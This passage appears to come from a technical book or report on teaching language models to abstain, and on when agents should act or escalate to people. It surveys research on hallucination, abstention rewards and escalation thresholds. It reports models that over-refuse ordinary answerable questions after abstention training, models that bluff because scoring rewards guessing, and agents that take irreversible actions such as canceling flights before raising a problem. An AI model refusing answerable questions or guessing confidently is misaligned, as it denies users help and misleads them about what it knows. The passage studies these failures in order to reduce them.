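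John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, which the university released through Berkeley Talks as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reported his example, a training question that asks for the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off about Han Solo. If the model never saw the answer, "Solo", in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer without knowing. The people who write training data can't avoid this because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman thought fine-tuning on written examples could teach a model how to express doubt, but that teaching it when to do so would take reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and gets a score for each.

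A model can easily copy the wording of doubt without being uncertain. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added phrases such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" to trivia prompts. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that weakened the claim and 40% after phrases that strengthened it. In a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty in questions. A model's "I think" may therefore reflect how people write on such sites more than how likely the answer is to be right.

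Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, extended Schulman's argument to models that learn from another model's answers. They may learn to make things up where the other model knew more than they do, and to abstain where it knew less. One reader objected under Goldberg's post that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models with only supervised fine-tuning made up less than those with reinforcement learning, though another replied that this held only for the largest model. A second objection was that fine-tuning can change the whole network, so the model might simply learn the fact itself, such as that the film is called *Solo*.

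### Training on facts that are new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 of the model's answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none of them was right. By this measure, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

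The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the test results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

When the training set contains equal numbers of known and unknown facts, learning the known ones raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and memorizing the unknown ones lowers it by 4.2. The damage spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. After prolonged training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had previously got right every time, compared with 98.4% after training only on facts it had always got right.

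The readers were right that a model can learn *Solo* from fine-tuning, but it may lose other facts in the process. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of this harm by stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts. They report that Meta applied findings like these to Llama 3 by matching its fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

It is less clear whether Schulman's explanation is right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer open models and again saw accuracy on known facts fall, by about 15 points from its peak. If the model were learning a habit of answering without a basis, any unknown fact should do similar damage. They taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena",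 accuracy on real places dropped by as much as 39 points. When the names were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", it dropped by 0 to 4 points. This suggests that new facts do harm mostly by overwriting similar old ones. Adding a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2.

That result weakens Schulman's account of why models lose facts they had learned, but it provides little evidence about facts they never learned. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, and gave it no examples of declining to answer. Schulman worried mainly that a model would guess about things it had never learned.

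Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing that. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranging the data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers moved toward an even split between the two. It had learned a blind guess that fit its unfamiliar training examples, and it fell back on that guess.

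The same thing happened with "I don't know". When Kang and colleagues attached it to the unfamiliar trivia questions, the model declined more often as new questions got less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, the model's answers did not vary with familiarity.

A labeler's "I don't know" falls somewhere between these two arrangements. Facts that are obscure to people are often obscure to models too, so the labels would probably do better than random ones. But labelers and models also know different things. A model has read far more about German law than any labeler has, but it has read nothing about the platform's internal log.

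### Letting the model's answers set the target

Developers usually teach a chat model to say it does not know by having labelers write only correct answers, then testing which ones the model already knows. Before fine-tuning, they ask the model each question, say, ten times and count how often it is right. They keep the labeler's answer in the training data if the model is right often enough, and otherwise replace it with "I don't know."

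With a threshold of 75%, a question needs at least eight right answers out of ten. Ten tries give only a rough measure. A model that is right 80% of the time on a question will get seven or fewer right in about a third of tests, and the team will then teach it to decline a question it should answer. More tries reduce this error but require more computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed over 15 million answers to sort their whole dataset.

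Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used a simpler test in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each training question once, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. One try is a crude test of whether the model knows a particular answer, but over many similar questions the share marked "sure" approaches the model's accuracy.

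In another version, they replaced the answers the model got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known". A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters then answered 44% of the factual test questions and got 87.1% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered all of them and got 66.5% right. On subjects missing from the training data, the model trained with the replaced answers answered 30% of the questions and got 76.1% of those right, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning answered all of them and got 41.8% right.

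Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that finds the model's limits without correct answers. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied replies as unsure. This version ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original did in 8 of 12 comparisons. But it marks half the questions as unsure no matter how many the model can answer correctly, and it marks a question as sure if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times. Checking against correct answers seems safer for a chatbot that explains rules, because one outdated rule could cause that kind of repeated mistake.

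Gekhman and colleagues tried the replacement method too. After training with "I don't know" as the answer for every unknown fact, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it got 43.0% of all the questions right. Prolonged training also no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

### Refusing too much

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers can rise simply because it answers fewer of them. In the first LLaMA result, the model answered 44% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right, so it correctly answered 38.3% of all the questions, down from 66.5%. Some of the lost correct answers were lucky guesses, but hardly all of them.

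The extreme case in R-Tuning's results is a model with 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions. It answered 2.4% of those on new subjects and got about a quarter of them right, no better than picking one of four options at random. It had learned to decline without learning which questions it could answer. (It knew very little about these subjects to begin with, so most of its refusals were reasonable.)

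Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which this kind of training cut the share of trivia questions a model got right from 45.1% to 28.6%. They give two reasons. First, questions that are nearly identical to the model can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so one gets an answer and the other gets "I don't know". Second, the model improves during fine-tuning while its labels stay the same. In a practice run on Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%.

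Their remedy is to do a practice run first and avoid labeling a question "I don't know" if the model improves on it. From the remaining questions, they use those with the least certain replies as examples of refusing and those with the most certain replies as examples of answering. They report better overall results, but the method discards many borderline questions, which Gekhman and colleagues found valuable. In their work, fine-tuning on facts the model got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

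Models can also learn to say "I don't know" in response to the wrong cue. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a chat model gets before every conversation. This is easy to do, but the moderation team could later remove the chatbot's caution without noticing when they rewrite the system prompt.

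*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) still lists refusing too much and making things up as possible results of training models to abstain. It proposes basing the training targets on the model's internal beliefs to reduce both.

### How to score "I don't know"

Whether declining more often is an improvement depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model should always guess, just as labelers guess when they aren't paid for skipping.

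Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues argued in 2025 that the training after pretraining makes models bluff by treating "I don't know" as being as bad as an error. Santosh Vempala, one of the four, explained the work in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Pretraining already makes some false statements unavoidable, because a model can't always tell valid statements from invalid ones, and later training makes this worse. The four propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. Their work is entirely theoretical, but the argument about scoring needs little more than arithmetic. An April 2026 article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cited in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), is also about this argument.

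The size of the penalty sets the decision threshold. Suppose the model should answer only if its chance of being right, p, is above t. The penalty for an error then has to be t/(1 − t), because

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it does better to decline. These are the moderation team's costs in another form, because an error scores four points less than a right answer and "I don't know" scores one point less.

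The table applies both ways of scoring to the results of Gekhman and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, per 100 questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, ordinary | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43 | −128 |
| PaLM 2-S, with "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36 | −31 |
| LLaMA 13B, ordinary | 66.5 | 33.5 | 0 | 67 | −34 |
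| LLaMA 13B, with "I don't know" | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 | 38 | 21 |

The models that learned to decline score lower than the others when wrong answers carry no penalty, and much higher when they do. A company that picks its chatbot by a benchmark without the penalty would reject the version that makes a sixth as many errors. Even with the penalty, PaLM 2-S scores below zero, so it would do better by declining every question. It was right on only 62% of the questions it answered, so it doesn't decline often enough for a team with a 75% threshold.

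Like the confidence rule for handing over posts, a penalty only helps if the model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated.

### Rewards for declining

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward that shapes the model's behavior. In 2023, Goldberg suggested giving a large positive reward for a right answer, a small positive one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, but warned that this is hard to get right.

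Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one but differed in the reward for declining. When declining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining earned 0, the model increasingly declined them. Under that second scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above 60%, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. *TruthRL* gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. A team that adopts the 60% or the 50% scheme unchanged gets a chatbot that answers more readily than a 75% threshold allows.

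*TruthRL* compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. Suppose the model produces eight answers, of which five are right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the average is (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375, so training makes "I don't know" less likely. With a penalty of 3, the average is (5 − 6)/8 = −0.125, so training makes it more likely. That is the right change for a penalty of 3, which favors answering only when more than 75% of attempts are right, because here only five of the seven attempts, or 71%, were right.

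If none of the eight replies is "I don't know", there is no such reply to reinforce. Goldberg therefore suggests first using supervised examples to get the model to say it sometimes. Which questions get that answer matters less at that stage, because the rewards can correct the model's choices later.

Rewards also require a way to recognize errors. Without an answer key, a reward model scores the answers, and Kang and colleagues found that it also guesses blindly when an answer is unfamiliar. It rated new unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, and as false if they were all false. They found that overrating does more harm than underrating, because the chat model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This is a reason not to let labelers mark an answer they can't check as correct just because it sounds plausible.

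A fixed threshold suits a chatbot with one kind of task. If some questions are riskier than others, a model that outputs its confidence is more useful, because the team can decide what to do with it. Researchers train for this with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. One such rule subtracts the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 at 60% confidence and 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 at 90% confidence.

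On its own, this rule lets a model give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose no points. Adding one point for a right answer closes this loophole. If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study which found that ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers produces "good test-takers" instead of "honest communicators". The study proposes proper scoring rules as the remedy. More work like this has appeared in 2026. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) cites Abstain-R1, on calibrated abstention with clarification after a refusal, and a paper on rewarding models for how they handle questions with missing premises.

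### Questions that nobody can answer

A chatbot should also decline some questions for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. The survey *Know Your Limits* distinguishes between whether a question has an answer, whether the model can give it, and whether the model should. For example, "Why did you remove my post?" has no answer if the user doesn't say which post, and neither does "Why does the platform allow gambling ads?" if the platform bans them.

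R-Tuning seemed to handle unanswerable questions very well. The 13-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on any questions of this kind, declined 95.9% of questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. It also declined 98.2% of questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a made-up animal. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 6.0% and 2.4%. But these test sets contained only questions that should be declined, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. A fair test pairs them with similar questions that do have answers, as *AgentAbstain* does for agents.

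Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, first released in 2025, covers many kinds of unanswerable questions. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench found that fine-tuning models to reason step by step makes them worse at abstaining. This fits the argument about scoring, since training for reasoning typically rewards correct answers to problems that can all be solved. Such training does little to teach a model that a problem might be missing a number.

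In September 2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* still described modern models as poor at abstaining on many kinds of unanswerable questions, citing AbstentionBench and a 2025 evaluation. Both predate the strongest current models, which may do better. The paper also cites evidence that learning to abstain in one subject often doesn't carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues had found some transfer to new subjects, mostly between similar sets of factual questions, though they called refusal a general skill that transfers to new tasks.

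*PhantomBench* tests models on concepts that don't exist, and found that a model's behavior on them reliably predicts how it treats rare real ones. The moderation team can therefore test its chatbot easily by asking about invented rules, such as what section 14c says about drone footage when there is no section 14c. No model can know the answer, so the team doesn't first have to find out what the chatbot has learned.

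### What labelers should write

Labelers are good judges of whether a question makes sense or leaves something out, because that can be seen from the question itself. They are poor judges of whether the chatbot knows the answer. A guideline for writing example answers could separate the two:

> Write an answer only if you have checked it. If you can't find the answer, choose NOT FOUND and leave the reply empty. Never write "I don't know" on the chatbot's behalf. If nobody could answer the question as it stands, choose UNANSWERABLE and write a reply that says what is false or missing.

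Like a CAN'T JUDGE pair, a question marked NOT FOUND stays out of training until someone who knows the subject has answered it. Replies to UNANSWERABLE questions go into training as written. For all other questions, the team tests the model and uses the results to choose either the labeler's answer or "I don't know" as the target. The team keeps the checked answer in its records either way.

The team needs that record of checked answers because an "I don't know" target is only right for the model it was tested on. When the team switches to a stronger model, some of the old targets will train it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly. The team can use the checked answers to rerun the test without asking the labelers for anything new.

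The test should also match the conditions in which the chatbot will work. If the chatbot will be able to search the platform's rules, it should be able to search them during the test. It may then find the date of the gambling ban, and training it to refuse just because it doesn't remember the date would teach it not to search.

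## Agents that must act or ask a person

A chatbot that answers a question it should have declined gives the user a wrong answer, but an agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, can take an action that nobody can undo. Suppose the moderation team builds an agent to handle appeals from users whose accounts it has suspended. The agent reads the appeal, looks up the posts, decides whether they broke a rule, restores or deletes the account, and writes to the user. At each step it either carries out the next action or refers it to a person.

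### A decision at every step

The harm a mistake can do varies from step to step. Looking up the wrong post does none, while deleting the wrong account may be irreversible. The agent may also discover a reason to stop only after it has started. In one task from *AgentAbstain*, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook under conditions that contradict each other. Seven models canceled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction.

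That benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act in one and stop in the other. On average, 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned evidence of it. The models declined about equally often whether a task would change something (63%) or only produce a report (62%), so the risk of lasting damage didn't make them noticeably more careful.

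Training data may contain few examples of people stopping to ask for help. Suppose the team logs 1,000 appeals of eight steps each, and its staff referred one step to an expert in 100 of them. Referrals make up 100 of the 8,000 steps, so a model that never asks anyone still matches 98.75% of the log. The true number of referrals may be higher, because the software doesn't record questions asked in person. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) used GPT-5 to write training tasks in which an agent might need outside help, and used strong language models in place of the human experts.

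Benchmarks add to the problem by rewarding lucky guesses, as they do with chat models. Most give complete instructions and score only the result. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 database and coding tasks. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who revealed a missing fact only when asked about it. Four leading models of the time solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks with complete information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask. On the coding tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

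Checking the instructions for gaps before work starts wouldn't have helped much. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

### How sure eight models want to be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied a single decision to act or escalate, which makes its causes easier to see. They used records of whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowdworkers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. A model first predicted the outcome and gave its reason in one sentence. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human.

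The researchers gave each model an accuracy figure with every case to separate its caution from its estimate of its own ability. For an applicant with a credit score above 700, for example, the prompt might state that, according to a simple prediction program, 91% of such applications were approved. They ran 250 cases in each condition, fitted a straight line to the escalation rates, and calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

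| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. The values are approximate because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, but the differences between models are far too large to be caused by the fit. Neither size nor family explains them, since the two Qwen models are 25 percentage points apart and the two GPT-5 models are 38 points apart.

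None of the eight models is within five points of the 75% that follows from the moderation team's costs. They had no basis for matching it, because this part of the study didn't tell them what an error or an escalation cost. The table shows their defaults, and a team that doesn't state its costs gets the default of whichever model it uses.

Models' escalation rates also depend on the subject of the case. Qwen3.5-9B was among the models least likely to escalate on other subjects, but it escalated 68% of the time on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The five other models tested on these dilemmas escalated at least 84% of the time, and removing the accuracy figure made little difference for most of them.

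### Confidence and caution vary separately

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the main tests without the accuracy figure, to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a figure and when the prompt gives an accuracy of 85%, they put its own estimate at 85%. This assumes that the model's own estimate affects escalation in the same way as a figure in the prompt, which escalation rates alone can't confirm.

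By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

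An overconfident model in effect uses a lower threshold than the one it was given. If it follows the 75% rule but overestimates its chance of being right by 27 points, it acts whenever its real chance is above 48%, which on a yes-or-no question is nearly always.

A model's confidence doesn't show how readily it escalates. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy, yet was still among the models that escalated most readily. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy in most conditions and escalated least readily. The moderation team would have to measure both a model's confidence and its threshold for escalating, since correcting one doesn't correct the other.

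### Stating the costs

The easiest remedy is to state in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." They also tried extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it replies. The table shows how often two models made the right choice, which was to escalate when the accuracy figure was below 75% and to act when it was above.

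| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With extended thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much alone. Thinking made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. With both changes it gained 16.8 points, apparently because it needed the costs as a reason to escalate and the thinking to work out when. GPT-5-mini gained 11.1 points from the costs alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting includes some reasoning. (The runs with extended thinking used only 50 cases per condition, so those figures are less precise.)

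Even at its best, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

### Training on worked examples

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on answers that calculate whether to escalate. Each answer subtracts the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio and compares the result with 1, the cost of escalating. At 70% accuracy and a ratio of four, the expected cost of acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the answer is to escalate. The training cases covered hotels, loans and comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50.

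The fine-tuned model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of test cases on every dataset, with all three ways of describing the costs in the prompt. It was right every time on the films, which it hadn't trained on.

Without the accuracy figure, the same model was right in 84.7% of hotel cases and 84.0% of loan cases. These averages are high partly because they cover all six cost ratios, and at some of them the choice hardly depends on accuracy. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so a made-up 80% leads the model to escalate, which is almost always right. At a ratio of four, the same 80% leads it to act, even if its real accuracy is 65%. At that ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

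So the model had learned the rule but not how to judge its own accuracy. Its training didn't require that, because it could always copy the figure from the prompt. A working agent rarely gets such a figure. The moderation team could supply one from an audit, for example by telling the agent that experts agreed with 91% of its past decisions on spam appeals. The team would need to give a separate figure for each kind of appeal, because an overall average would hide the kinds the agent handles badly.

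### What to record with an escalation

These results suggest that labelers should record the reason for an escalation and the downsides of escalating and of acting, as well as the decision itself. Examples with this information should transfer to new tasks better than examples marked only "escalate" or "act". This is an inference, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call the worked reasoning critical but report no model trained on the decisions alone for comparison. The films were also an easy test of transfer, since the subject changed but the arithmetic stayed the same.

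For the appeals agent, a full record might look like this:

> The next action would be to restore the account, but the decision is to escalate because two people claim to own it and the log doesn't record who opened it. Restoring it has about a 60% chance of being right. An error counts as six reviews, and asking counts as one.

The threshold is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, so escalating is right. Suppose the team later adds a way to undo a mistaken restoration, making an error only twice as bad as a review. The threshold is then 50%, and the team can change the label to "act" without anyone reviewing the case again. A label of just "escalate" would be out of date, and the team couldn't tell from the dataset. The reason can be one of the codes that labelers already use for posts, with a few words of detail.

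With bare labels, the model also has to infer what the escalated cases have in common, and it may learn a superficial pattern. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) fine-tuned models to recognize questions that a robot can't answer from what it sees. The models scored well, but they scored about as well with random images or no images, because they had learned to rely on the wording of the questions.

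*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows that a rule can agree with human labels at a high rate yet rarely respond to important changes in a scenario. Three computer science students judged whether an agent should act or check with the user in 156 short scenarios. A three-line keyword rule agreed with their majority label 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of ten language models did. But when one important feature of a scenario changed, such as whether a deletion could be undone, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, as a deliberate counterexample, so it shows only that such labels wouldn't rule out a rule like this, not that training on them would produce one.

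*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 7B, a model that had learned to abstain whenever the documents it retrieved didn't contain the answer. The test also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge. Trust-Align abstained correctly on 89.7% of the questions it should have declined, up from 57.0% before that training, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. It kept applying the documents-only rule it had learned, even though this test used a broader one.

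### Evidence against recording reasons

The best counterevidence comes from Trinh and colleagues, who trained a model to ask better questions without giving it any written reasons or costs. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Training on database tasks improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, so they conclude that the model learned a general skill.

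The two kinds of task did share the same question tool and the same types of gap. By contrast, *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models trained to abstain on questions about time struggled to do the same on other subjects. The rewards also implicitly set a threshold for asking. Leaving aside the reward at the end, a question raises the expected reward when it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. If the colleague's time becomes more valuable, the team has to change the rewards and retrain the model.

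Labelers' reasons may also be less reliable than their decisions. Pochampally's students agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they also had to choose between asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing, the score fell to 0.44. A team that trains on reasons should have a second person check a sample of them.

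Some cases may need neither recorded reasons nor training. Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled whether to act or ask, and their accuracy was 97.3% to 100%. A rule such as "Always ask before deleting an account" belongs in the agent's instructions. Records of reasons and costs are more useful for cases that no such rule settles.

Whatever their source, labels should be collected during real work if possible. All ten models Pochampally tested checked with the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgments and 4.2% of tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear, but an agent trained only to judge proposed actions may ask far less often when it carries out tasks.

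### Handing over partway through

An agent that works in steps also has to choose when to hand over. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyzes a small model that can pass its task to a stronger one at any point. If the small model's only alternative is to finish the task alone, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

(chance that the helper is right) − (cost of handing over − cost of the remaining steps) / (cost of an error).

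If the moderation team's experts are right 90% of the time, the agent's threshold for handing over is 0.65 just before the end of the task, the same as a labeler's. If the remaining steps would take 40% as much work as a review, the threshold rises to 0.75, because handing over now also saves the agent that work.

This rule does not account for what the agent may learn by continuing. In Shaikh's simulation, 68% of the tasks were handed over under this rule, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. Under a rule that accounted for future evidence, only 40% were handed over and 96.0% of the final answers were right, at a lower cost. With that second rule, the small model continued unless its chance of success fell below a threshold, which was 2% to 8% before the last step and 75% at the last step.

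Waiting like this is safe when the intermediate steps are only reasoning, as they are in this simulation. But if the appeals agent's next step is to delete an account, the damage could be done before more evidence arrives. The agent should then apply the full threshold before that step, however many steps are left.

Shaikh considers calibration more important than the choice of rule. When 30% of the small model's failures looked like successes, the share of correct answers dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed over less often, because it had no sign of a problem. Shaikh advises against training a model directly on whether to escalate or continue, and prefers to estimate the chance of success separately from the costs. If prices change, the team only has to recalculate the thresholds. This supports recording costs separately from decisions, though it isn't evidence that written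 reasons help a model learn.

*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar design for robots. A robot's control model gets a help score after every five actions. If four of the last five scores are above a threshold, or one is very high, a general-purpose model called Astra takes over. Astra can correct the robot's movement or hand control back.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains on whether past help was useful. For a robot that explores an area, help counts as useful if the robot covers much more ground afterward. The moderation team could likewise record whether the expert changed the agent's decision. This approach has the same weakness as the team's escalation log, because it measures the value of help only where someone gave it.

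Some systems let the agent finish before deciding whether a person should check the result. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that two agents with similar success rates can need very different amounts of review. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 appeals right, and the team reviews the 30 with the lowest confidence. If those 30 include 18 of one agent's 20 errors, two remain, whereas 14 remain if the other agent's errors are spread evenly across confidence levels. Review at this stage suits work that nobody has acted on yet, such as a draft reply, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted an account.

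### Handovers in customer service

The largest field study of handovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer-service workers. About half supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, and took over when software flagged a problem or when they saw fit. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar chats that other workers handled without it. Customers gave ratings from 1 to 5.

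| Why a worker took over | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat when the AI agent lacked an ability, but did much worse once the customer was angry. Angry customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem. The software usually flagged frustration late in the chat, and the workers who then took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues suspect these workers saw little chance of saving the conversation.

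The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The matching accounts for the type of issue and for the customer's and worker's backgrounds, but not for which customers would have become angry with a human too. Still, with only an "escalate" label, a handover that worked and one that came too late would count as equally good examples. Recording why each handover happened, and at which step, would let the team train the agent to hand over sooner.

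*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that uses fixed rules to decide when to hand over to a person, rather than learning when to do so. The agent's language model can propose a handover, but the rules make the decision based on the state of the conversation. After a handover, the support worker sees the agent's attempted reply and the help articles it found, and marks what went wrong. The system uses this feedback mainly to make later handovers unnecessary. If the right article was there but ranked too low, the case becomes training data for the ranking model. If the agent had the right article and still chose the wrong answer, the case can become a preference pair. If no article covered the question, someone has to write one.

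## Checking what the model has learned to defer on

A model that defers on a fifth of posts may be deferring on those it would get wrong, those its labelers found awkward, or a roughly random selection. To find out which, the moderation team needs an expert-labeled test set drawn at random from the whole queue, including posts that labelers skipped or escalated. Because labels for those posts are not missing at random, leaving them out would distort the test as much as it distorts training.

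### Errors among the posts the model keeps

Suppose the test set has 1,000 posts, and the model would get 150 wrong if it decided them all. It defers on 200, so its coverage is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate on the 800 posts it decides, depends on how many of the 150 posts it would get wrong are among the 200 it defers on. The last column assumes that experts are always right and that one error counts as much as four reviews.

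| Errors among the 200 deferred posts | Errors left | Selective risk | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 of 800 | 7.5% | 440 |
| 40 | 110 of 800 | 13.75% | 640 |
| 30 (random deferral) | 120 of 800 | 15% | 680 |
| No deferral | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 600 |

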